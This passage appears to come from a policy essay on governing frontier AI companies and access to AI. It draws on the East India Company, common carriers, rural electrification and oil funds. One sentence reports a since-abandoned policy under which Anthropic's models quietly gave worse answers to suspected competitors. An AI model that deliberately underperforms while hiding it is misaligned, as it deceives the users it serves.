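| 1833 | Ended the Company's trading altogether | The Company governed India for the state, and Indian taxes paid its shareholders' dividends |
| 1858 | Transferred the government and the army to the Crown | Indians had no vote on who governed them |

The weakness of the 1773 Act became obvious in 1782, when the House of Commons called for the recall of Warren Hastings, the governor-general. The directors agreed, but the shareholders overruled them and Hastings stayed. The 1784 Act stopped shareholders from reversing decisions that the Board had approved. It also declared conquest contrary to the nation's wishes, but the Company went on to conquer much of India. A governor could start a war long before ministers in London heard of it, and they were often happy to keep the territory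 he won.

Bringing the Company under control took 85 years, partly because Parliament feared who would get the power next. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill to put the Company under named commissioners, most of them his allies. His opponents feared that a government with so many well-paid Indian jobs to hand out could buy a permanent majority. George III let it be known that he would consider anyone who voted for the bill an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. The following year's Act left most appointments with the directors for the same reason.

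Parliament also had a financial interest in the Company. In 1767 the Company had agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many MPs owned its shares. The Company's charter usually ran for 20 years, so reformers had most leverage when it came up for renewal. Merchants shut out of the trade campaigned at those times, and won much of what they wanted in 1813 and 1833. The last step followed the rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's soldiers.

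Crown rule ended the conflict between governing India and paying dividends from it, but it did not make the government answer to Indians. The famine of 1876–78 killed more than five million people, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million. Parliament's supervision was also weaker than it looked. Until 1919, Indian taxes paid the salary of the minister responsible for India, so the Commons did not vote on it each year. If a government nationalised an AI company, the company's leaders would similarly answer to ministers but not necessarily to the people their decisions affected.

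Modern governments can get orders to the organisations they supervise much faster than 18th-century ministers could. An order to Calcutta took half a year to arrive, whereas in June 2026 a single directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. But if an AI company or agency gained control of force or revenue of its own, supervisors would probably have much less than 85 years to respond.

### Why elites accept rules that bind them

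In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast offer a theory of when powerful people give up personal privileges for impersonal rules, which give the same right to anyone who meets the stated conditions. They argue that most states have kept the peace by giving powerful people privileges that they would lose by fighting. These privileges depend on who a person is and whom they know.

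They think a society can make this change once it meets three conditions. The law must bind members of the elite when they deal with one another. Organisations, including the state, must be able to outlive the people who lead them. And the political system must control everyone who can use organised violence. Without these, a powerful person has good reason to keep personal privileges, because a court might not protect their rights, a successor might cancel their agreements, or a rival with soldiers might ignore both. The theory rests mainly on the histories of Britain, France and the United States, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a prediction.

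The East India Company outlived its founders and had rights in court, but it kept its own army until 1858. AI developers have no armies, and they can sue the government, as Anthropic did in 2026. But an unpublished rule on access, like the White House's framework, fails the first condition. The third condition would be less securely met if armed forces came to rely on AI systems whose loyalty only the developer could check.

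The theory also gives some hope, because AI leaders have reason to fear one another. 80,000 Hours similarly says that most powerful people would lose if one small group took control. A company that might fall behind would benefit from rules that restrain whoever is ahead, and it is more likely to accept them while it is still unclear who will be ahead.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must balance investors' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance the two. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. The company therefore created a trust whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company's success.

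The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to act through the directors.

Accounts differ on how secure the trust's majority is. Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who could break a tie. But that director cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If this is right, the trust needs the founders' cooperation to secure a fourth vote.

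Nasdaq-listed companies normally need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's formal control of the board has therefore helped a founder gain influence over who sits on the board.

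The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders can also end the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The newer rule protects the trust better against outside investors, but not against united founders.

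Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, worries that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. They would have a financial reason to do so, since each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing and employees together held about $232 billion. However, Anthropic paused new releases less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The pause shows that its leaders can choose caution, but not whether the trust could impose it if they objected.

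Outsiders will find it hard to judge the strength of Anthropic's trust beforehand. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. Before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust agreement was not public and that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. Publishing the agreement would at least let shareholders and journalists know when someone had broken it.

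### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The board's legal authority did not change during those four days, but nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and the board could not have replaced them. In Emerson's terms, the board depended on its employees more than they depended on OpenAI. The employees used this power to rescue a leader, but they could also use it to stop one. A company that had automated most of its research would have less to fear from a walkout.

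OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, made safety commitments a condition of accepting the reorganisation. Either could take OpenAI to court without owning a share in it, which gives the public a stronger representative than it has at Anthropic, although an attorney general can act only on information that somebody reveals.

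### Evaluators, auditors and the White House Accord

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can see unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators and METR's review of Anthropic's data are steps in this direction. The evaluators' main power is to report what they find. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the company can decide what they see and end the arrangement at any time.

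Bank supervision is a stronger version of this idea. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and these examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records. Yet dozens of examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders lost more than $6 billion, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld important information from them. Evaluators at AI companies have less legal power than bank examiners and are trying to understand something less familiar.

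It also matters who chooses and pays the inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than smoke, but an auditor hired by an AI company would have much the same wish to keep its client.

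The White House Accord of September 2026 leaves this conflict of interest in place. It requires an outside auditor but, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. It also does not cover the whole industry. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

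Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). For now, each company's board is the accord's main enforcer. The Federal Trade Commission might be another, since it can act against companies that deceive customers, for instance by claiming an independent audit that never took place.

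The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but this carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A stricter private agreement could lead to more suits, which is a good reason for Congress to set the rules itself. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require strong internal risk management and outside evaluation.

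Illinois's AI law requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. States can enforce these laws in court, which makes them a stronger check than voluntary promises that companies can abandon. The Illinois requirement will still be weak if companies can choose a lenient auditor, so a validation process like California's would be a useful addition.

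The federal government may also try to overturn state laws. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that a new Justice Department body will absorb the work of an earlier task force that the administration created to challenge state AI rules.

### Government users

These checks all apply to companies. A federal agency that uses a frontier model has not signed the accord, and a state generally cannot regulate the federal government. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. If officials get early access to a model in secret, outsiders cannot know what they use it for.

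The officials who advise on oversight also run some of the agencies that need it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton wants a system for reporting AI incidents and is considering requiring developers to use it. An agency's own misuse of a model would not necessarily count as an incident. The Force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

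The Pentagon has a committee on advanced AI too. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires it to meet at least every three months and the deputy secretary of defence to report by 31 January 2027. The committee's tasks include studying how people can override AI systems. The report will give Congress some information, but the department is reporting on itself.

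Courts are independent of the agencies, but they can hear a case only if someone can show harm. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to monitor them. People affected by a secret AI system would face the same obstacle. Inspectors general can investigate from inside the agencies, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

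Suppliers can also refuse, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the government could turn to Anthropic's competitors. A contract term ruling out such uses would work much better if every leading developer insisted on it, or if Congress wrote it into law.

Congress has the most power here because it controls funding and its intelligence committees can see classified material. It would still need technical help from outside the agencies. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and auditors access to the best AI capabilities when wide release would be unsafe. Congress could also require agencies to record the instructions they give to advanced AI systems, and keep a copy in an office of its own. With only the record, it would be like British ministers after 1773, who could read the East India Company's letters from India but not overrule its directors. It would also need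 a quick way to suspend a particular use, such as a rule that funding stops unless the committees approve the use within a set number of days.

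## Legal duties on those who control something others need

Boards, auditors and Congress can restrain the people who run an AI company or a government programme, but they offer little to a customer who only wants to know why a supplier refused to serve it. English and American law has long given some customers a claim against the supplier. Medieval innkeepers and ferrymen had to take any traveller who could pay, because someone they turned away at nightfall had nowhere else to go. Judges applied the same rule to common carriers, businesses that carried goods for the public. Legislatures later extended it to railways and telephones, and added further duties.

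| Duty | What it requires | Example | How it was first enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all comers | Accept anyone who pays and meets reasonable conditions | Inns, ferries, carriers | The refused customer sued |
| Charge without discrimination | Ask the same price for the same service | US railways from 1887 | A commission heard complaints and went to court |
| Connect with rivals | Let a competitor's customers use the network | AT&T from 1913 | The Justice Department threatened an antitrust suit |
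| Reach unprofitable customers | Extend service to places that cost more than they pay | US farms from 1935 | The government lent money to whoever would build |

### Grain elevators, railways and telephones

In the early 1870s, much of the Midwest's grain passed through 14 large storage buildings in Chicago, called elevators. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on prices every year. Illinois set a maximum price in 1871, and the firm Munn and Scott refused to take out the licence the law required. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court sided with the state, seven to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control of it. He wrote that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce", a phrase he took from the owners' lawyers, and that the owners charged everyone who passed.

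Justice Stephen Field objected that the public has an interest in almost every business, so Waite's reasoning would let a legislature set the price of anything. Control is easier to defend on the grounds that customers lack alternatives. Farmers could not avoid the Chicago elevators, and all nine firms that ran them charged the price they had agreed on.

A maximum price does not stop a supplier from favouring one customer over another. In 1885 a small Ohio railway charged George Rice, an independent oil producer, 35 cents to carry a barrel of oil but charged Standard Oil only 10. It paid 25 of Rice's 35 cents to Standard Oil. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish their rates, keep them reasonable, give no customer an undue preference and exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms.

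The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created a commission to hear complaints against railways, but a railway could ignore its orders until a court enforced them. By a common count, the railways won 15 of the 16 cases that reached the Supreme Court by 1905. The Court also ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set future rates, and Congress did not give it that power until 1906. Shippers therefore had a right to fair rates for 19 years before they had an effective way to enforce it.

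AT&T, the largest American telephone company, refused to connect smaller competitors to its long-distance lines and bought many of them. The Justice Department had already brought one antitrust suit against AT&T when Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of the company, wrote to the attorney general in December 1913. In the letter, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

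Under the promise, independents had to meet AT&T's technical standards, and their customers paid extra for each call. AT&T did not have to connect local calls between competing networks, so some businesses still needed two telephones. In 1921 Congress made it easier for telephone companies to merge, and by 1934 AT&T had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. Connection helped independents survive where AT&T did not operate, but it helped those that competed with AT&T much less. The White House Accord of 2026 is also a voluntary promise used in place of a law, but unlike AT&T's, it is not backed by a lawsuit.

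### Electricity for American farms

A duty to serve everyone on the network doesn't help people the network doesn't reach. In 1930 fewer than 10% of American farms had electricity. Private utilities were reluctant to extend lines to rural areas because a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country, according to a trade journal quoted in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). When the industry's own association built lines to 359 rural families, it lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

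An experiment in Red Wing, Minnesota was more encouraging. Farms there used 50% more electricity than the organisers had predicted, although only eight farms took part and they had free use of the appliances.

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, and the Rural Electrification Act gave it a lasting legal basis in 1936. The agency offered cheap loans to anyone who would serve farms, rather than ordering utilities to do so. When private companies showed little interest, farmers formed cooperatives to borrow the money. Members typically paid $5 to join and elected a board. The cooperative could borrow the full cost of its lines, usually over 25 years at about 3% interest, and repay it from members' bills. In 1944, Congress cut the rate to 2% and allowed repayment over 35 years.

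Borrowers also had to show that they could buy electricity cheaply, so cooperatives near power plants found it easier to get loans. Other federal loans helped households pay for wiring and appliances. The cost of a mile of line, which had been $13,500 to $16,000 in 1990 dollars, fell below $7,200 under the programme. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, more than three-quarters by 1950 and nearly all by 1960. By 1955 the agency had paid for more than 1.4 million miles of line, serving 4.8 million customers. Private utilities and other federal projects connected many of the remaining farms.

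To measure electricity's effects on rural areas, Lewis and Severnini compared 2,162 rural counties as more than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Farms closer to a plant were more likely to get electricity. Utilities had not chosen the sites to serve farmers, since rural customers used less than a tenth of a typical plant's output. The method measures the effect of being near a plant, not the effect of the 1936 Rural Electrification Act. But Lewis and Severnini cite research by Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback that found gains in farming from the Rural Electrification Administration's loans.

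In the short run, electricity raised the value of farmland and homes and kept more people in farming. It had no clear effect on local incomes, and gains in farm employment roughly matched losses in manufacturing. Lewis and Severnini estimate that access was worth $2,400 a year to the average farm, or 24% of its income, and that about 60% of this benefit came from better living conditions. At that value, three farms on a mile of line would together gain $7,200 a year, as much as the line cost to build.

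The estimate is uncertain because it attributes the whole effect of being near a plant to electricity. Being ten miles closer to a plant raised land values by about 0.45% and the share of farms with electricity by only about 0.34 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that connecting every farm would more than double land values. If being near a plant brought any other advantage, the true benefit of electricity was smaller.

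The long-run result matters more for AI. In 2000, 40 years after the gap in access had closed, counties that got most of their improved access in the 1930s had 15% more people than similar counties that got it over the next two decades. Some of this growth probably came at other counties' expense, because people and businesses moved to places with a head start. The delay was also ten years or more, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a delay of a few months.

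Poorer countries have not had the same success. Masselus (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and the rest still used little electricity. Studies in India and Kenya also found little economic benefit in the early years, as katieauth notes in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*. Lewis and Severnini credit part of the American gains to easy loans for home improvements. Similarly, a free AI account may be of limited use to someone without the equipment or training to use it well.

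### A state that let printers police the press

Governments can also use gatekeepers for their own ends. In 1557 the English Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, and gave it a near-monopoly on printing. Its officers could search printers' premises and destroy illegal books. A member who entered a title in the Company's register also gained the sole right to print it. When the Company closed an unlicensed press, it protected its members from competition and enforced the law without the Crown having to pay for it.

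A decree of 1637 limited printing to 20 master printers, not counting those who worked for the Crown and the universities. Parliament abolished the court that issued the decree in 1641. About 850 titles survive from 1640 and about 4,000 from 1642, though the disputes that led to the civil war also contributed to the increase. Parliament soon brought licensing back, and an Act of 1662 again required official approval before publication. But the guild was an unreliable censor. Roger L'Estrange, who supervised the press for Charles II, complained that its members sold banned books themselves and protected one another.

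In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew the Licensing Act. Its stated reasons concerned monopoly, high prices and intrusive searches more than freedom of opinion. Printers soon set up in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The Stationers' Company lobbied unsuccessfully to restore the old system. The government could still prosecute people for what they published, and it taxed newspapers from 1712, but it no longer decided who could own a press.

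The US government would be offering AI developers a similar bargain if it let only a few of them sell the strongest models and expected them to monitor their customers in return. It has not gone that far. Its plan to exempt lower-cost open models from vetting would leave many others free to offer AI, and the Stationers' Company never had to accept such competition.

### When the regulator serves the industry

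The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 and gives ten firms $10 million each. Each firm would spend millions to keep the rule, while no customer would spend a day fighting it to save a dollar. Stigler thought established firms prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract newcomers seeking a share.

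Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways mainly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This is only a correlation across 48 states. In a more striking case, the federal board that regulated airlines received 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to enter the main scheduled market, and approved none.

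Competition is the usual alternative to regulation, but it can fail too. Chicago's elevator owners fixed prices without a regulator's help, and private utilities left nine in ten farms without power. Regulatory capture also isn't permanent. In 1978, Congress ended federal control of airline routes and fares despite opposition from most large airlines, which is hard to explain with Stigler's theory.

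Removing every rule would not produce many new frontier AI developers, because the compute costs too much. Badly designed rules could still protect existing developers, especially if only those developers have read them, as Stan argues about the White House's secret framework. Outsiders have a better chance if they can start a complaint, see earlier decisions and have their case decided by someone other than the gatekeeper.

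### Criteria, reasons and an appeal

For a restricted model, a duty to serve all comers would mean serving everyone who meets published conditions. Nothing currently requires the US government to do this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the executive branch can keep a model off the market without published reasons, a fixed threshold or an appeal. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice-chair of the government's new AI task force, expects to use export controls again on companies that don't "cooperate". Companies would struggle to comply without a definition of cooperation.

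A company can go to court, although the Cato Institute claims it cannot. Anthropic has sued the government this year, with mixed results. But Congress has exempted export controls from the ordinary rules under which judges review agencies' decisions, so a company challenging them would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

Federal explosives law combines strict control of something dangerous with rights for applicants. The government must issue a licence to anyone who meets the legal conditions, and it must decide within 90 days. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and hold a hearing on request, and the applicant can then go to court. Lawyers call this a "shall issue" system. Under a "may issue" system, officials can refuse a qualified applicant at their discretion, which is how the approval of AI customers appears to work.

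The duty should be strictest where a customer has the fewest alternatives. Officials who control access to several developers' models should therefore have the strongest obligation to publish criteria and hear appeals. A developer that chooses its own customers could have a lighter duty as long as its competitors sell something similar.

### A refused application

Suppose a firm with 40 employees maintains control software for 60 small water utilities and wants to use a restricted model to look for flaws in the software. The published criteria require applicants to protect an essential service, name every user, keep the model on secure equipment and have a plan to fix the flaws they find.

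| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The firm applies for eight named users |
| 14 | The gatekeeper refuses because three of them work on personal laptops |
| 20 | The firm replaces the laptops and asks for a review |
| 30 | The gatekeeper refuses again, now saying that the firm serves too few people |
| 34 | The firm appeals to an independent panel |
| 55 | The panel orders the gatekeeper to admit the firm |

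The first refusal is useful because it names a fault the firm can correct in a few days. The second relies on a condition that isn't in the published criteria. The panel also looks at a record of earlier decisions, with the applicants' names removed, and finds that the gatekeeper has admitted two smaller firms. The panel grants the eight users access, but only to examine software the firm maintains, and lets the gatekeeper log everything they do.

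The firm wins its appeal but waits 55 days, nearly as long as the two months between the launches of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. An attacker might have found the same flaws in its software by then. To limit the damage, the gatekeeper could run the model on the firm's software during the appeal and send the firm the results. The firm would then get most of the security benefit without controlling the model.

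A refusal based on secret intelligence would be harder to challenge. After the president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. With the same right, the water-software firm could learn that the problem was one employee and leave that person off the list. But Ralls already owned the wind farms. An applicant who has never had access has a weaker constitutional claim, so Congress would probably have to create the right by statute.

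### Serving everyone and keeping people safe

An appeal procedure will sometimes let in the wrong applicant. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for a model and ten of them intend to misuse it. The gatekeeper refuses nine of those ten and 50 honest applicants. If all 59 appeal, and the panel admits 40 of the honest ones and one attacker, the number of attackers with access rises from one to two.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what an attacker could do with the model. If the model finds software flaws, giving access to forty more defenders might justify letting in one more attacker, particularly if the gatekeeper logs use and can close an account quickly. If the model could help someone start a pandemic, one attacker would be too many, and very few applicants would have a legitimate need. A general duty to serve should not cover such abilities. Developers could instead remove or block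 them and offer the rest of the model to everyone, much as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 with added safeguards.

American railways have faced a milder version of this conflict. In 2009, Union Pacific argued that it should not have to carry chlorine, a poisonous gas, over long distances when customers could get it from closer suppliers. The federal board that oversees railways ruled that the company still had to accept the shipments. Other agencies set the safety rules, and a railway that followed them could not refuse customers because the cargo was dangerous. Under a similar division for AI, a safety agency would decide which abilities need restricting, developers would serve everyone eligible, and a separate panel would hear complaints.

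The comparison with chlorine has limits, because chlorine's dangers are well known and a new model's often are not. The safety agency would therefore need the power to suspend access immediately. The suspension could expire after, say, 14 days unless the agency gave its reasons to the panel. A 14-day limit would have forced the government to explain the export controls of June 2026, which lasted 18 days.

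Two other problems have partial solutions. Published criteria help attackers write convincing applications, so the gatekeeper could keep secret how it detects false ones, as tax authorities do. A developer that could be sued over any customer's misuse would look for excuses to refuse people. The law could protect it from liability for customers the panel told it to admit, provided it monitored them properly.

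### Equal terms and the freedom to leave

AI developers compete with some of their own customers, as railways would have if they had sold oil. Anthropic's abandoned policy of quietly giving worse answers to suspected competitors shows how easily a supplier could discriminate. A rule modelled on the 1887 Act would make developers publish prices, usage limits and restrictions, and apply them equally to rivals. Developers could still ban customers from using a model's answers to train a copy, as long as the ban covered everyone. The rule would not cover models that a developer keeps for its own research, because those models have no outside customers.

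Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that people can change chatbots fairly easily but will find it much harder to leave an AI agent that manages their accounts. The agent may have stored its user's preferences and have permission to use their bank account, calendar and email. Google, Meta and Microsoft are also building their agents into products people already use, such as Android, WhatsApp and Office.

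Suppose a rival agent is worth only 5 a year less to a user, but moving everything to it costs 25. The first supplier can then make demands that cost the user up to 30. A rule that cut the moving cost from 25 to 5 would lower that limit to 10.

Telephone regulation offers a precedent. Since 2003, American mobile companies have had to let departing customers keep their numbers. An agent's memory is much harder to transfer than a phone number, because it includes other people's messages and may make sense only to the company that built it. A useful rule would need a common format for preferences and instructions, and a simple way to cancel one agent's permissions and give them to another.

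Von Thun also wants platforms to let rival agents connect on fair terms, and agents to have a duty to act in their users' interests. Opening platforms would create security risks because a malicious agent could use the same connections. He campaigns for stronger competition policy, and he accepts that this market is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to appear. But a common format would be easier to agree on before one company's agent becomes the standard.

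### Publicly owned compute

Legal duties can make a supplier treat customers fairly, but they don't create chips for people who can't pay. Big suppliers of compute often prefer long contracts with the largest AI laboratories, while smaller laboratories struggle to find capacity, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. Public compute is the closest equivalent to the loans that brought electricity to farms.

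The main federal programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics and teachers access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*), a small number for a country with thousands of colleges.

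In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The money pays for coordination, training and an online portal, while partners supply much of the computing. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, and GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. Researchers who use NAIRR therefore still depend partly on the companies whose power public compute is supposed to offset. Senators have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

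A second programme offers $100 million for up to ten regional centres. NSF will again pay mainly for coordination and training, and expects states, universities, donors and companies to contribute the computers. The Rural Electrification Administration, by contrast, lent cooperatives the full cost of the lines. Regions with rich universities and generous donors will find it easier to raise their share, although the programme is meant to reduce unequal access.

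California has planned a public computing service called CalCompute but has not funded it. A section of the California Government Code calls for a cloud platform that is fully owned and hosted, preferably within the University of California. The section takes effect only once lawmakers provide the money, and they left CalCompute out of the 2026 budget. An independent group then formed its own consortium with the state agency's approval and plans to report by 1 January 2027, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

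A state report in November recommended paying for CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent safety evaluators. StateScoop reports that one aim is to let outside researchers test advanced systems. The surcharge would make CalCompute's income depend on a market that barely exists yet, and would make each evaluation more expensive. A charge on developers' sales would avoid both problems, though companies would probably oppose it more strongly.

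California's public colleges are further along. About 20 community college districts and university campuses already share AI computing over an existing fibre network, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to build a more independent system. Meanwhile, California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth about $56 million through 2029.

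The colleges' experience shows that public compute can replace only some of what AI companies provide. The University of California's San Diego campus runs open-weight models that its head of AI strategy considers adequate for the "vast majority of users", but it also offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI because some researchers need more capable ones. In Emerson's terms, the campus has a better alternative and would lose less if a company cut it off, but it still depends on those companies for the strongest models. A public computing service will also have to turn people away when demand exceeds supply. CalCompute's planners are supposed to propose a way of choosing users and projects, but the law does not require them to include a way to appeal.

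## Sharing ownership and profits with the public

Public computing gives people some access to AI, but the profits from the strongest models still go to the owners of the companies that build them. A government could share those profits through a public fund, which holds stocks and other investments for a whole population. The fund could replace part of the income people lose if AI reduces the value of their work, but it would not necessarily give them any say over the companies it invests in.

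How much say the public gets depends on the fund's rules, which cover what goes in, who votes the shares, who receives the income, and how to keep a government short of money from spending the capital. Norway and Alaska both built funds from oil money but chose different rules.

### Two funds built on oil

Norway pays the state's income from oil and gas into a fund that received its first deposit in 1996. The fund invests only outside Norway, in bonds, property and small stakes in thousands of companies. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* put the fund's value at $2.3 trillion in June 2026, or about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

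Money from Norway's fund can go only to the state budget, so citizens receive no direct payments. Since 2017 the guideline has been to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly what the government expects it to earn after inflation. At the June value, that comes to $69 billion, or about $12,300 per person, for services such as schools and hospitals. Parliament can spend more, as it did during the pandemic in 2020. The guideline has lasted mainly because the large parties agree on it.

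Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals would go into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not this capital. Since 1982 the state has used some of the earnings to pay every eligible resident an equal dividend each year. The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and was $1,000 in 2025. The fund held more than $80 billion that year, or about $110,000 per resident.

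Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the dividend, wanted to give every voter a reason to defend the fund. For a long time this worked. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the earnings for its budget, and 83% said no. But after oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state had a large deficit, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the dividend, like other spending, needs the legislature's approval every year. The 2025 payment was less than a third of what the old formula would have given.

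Alaska's constitution protected the capital but not the payments, and an ordinary law may not protect even the capital. Ireland, for example, set up a pension reserve fund in 2001 and barred withdrawals before 2025. When its banks failed, parliament changed the law, and the fund put about €20.7 billion into two of them.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, tests whether Alaska's dividend made people stop working by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job did not change measurably, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends locally and so created jobs for others. This is good evidence that a modest payment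 to everyone does not cause many people to stop working. It is much weaker evidence about a society in which many people cannot find work, because a dividend of this size doesn't replace a wage.

### How owning shares changes political views

Saumitra Jha's *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (2015) examines shareholders in England before the civil war of 1642. English overseas companies had begun to sell shares, so a landowner who knew nothing about trade could profit from a voyage to India. The king could damage these investments. In 1635, for example, Charles I licensed a rival to the East India Company despite its monopoly. Jha collected biographies of members of Parliament and found that shareholders were more likely than similar members without shares to support Parliament against the king. The association was strongest among those who were not merchants and had no other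 interest in overseas trade. Jha argues that shares gave landowners and merchants a common reason to limit the king's power.

However, the members who chose to buy shares may already have distrusted the king. Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem in *Valuing Peace* (2019) by handing out assets at random. Before Israel's March 2015 election, they gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 to $100. The recipients had an incentive to trade for up to seven weeks and got no political messages. They were about four to six percentage points more likely than a control group to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

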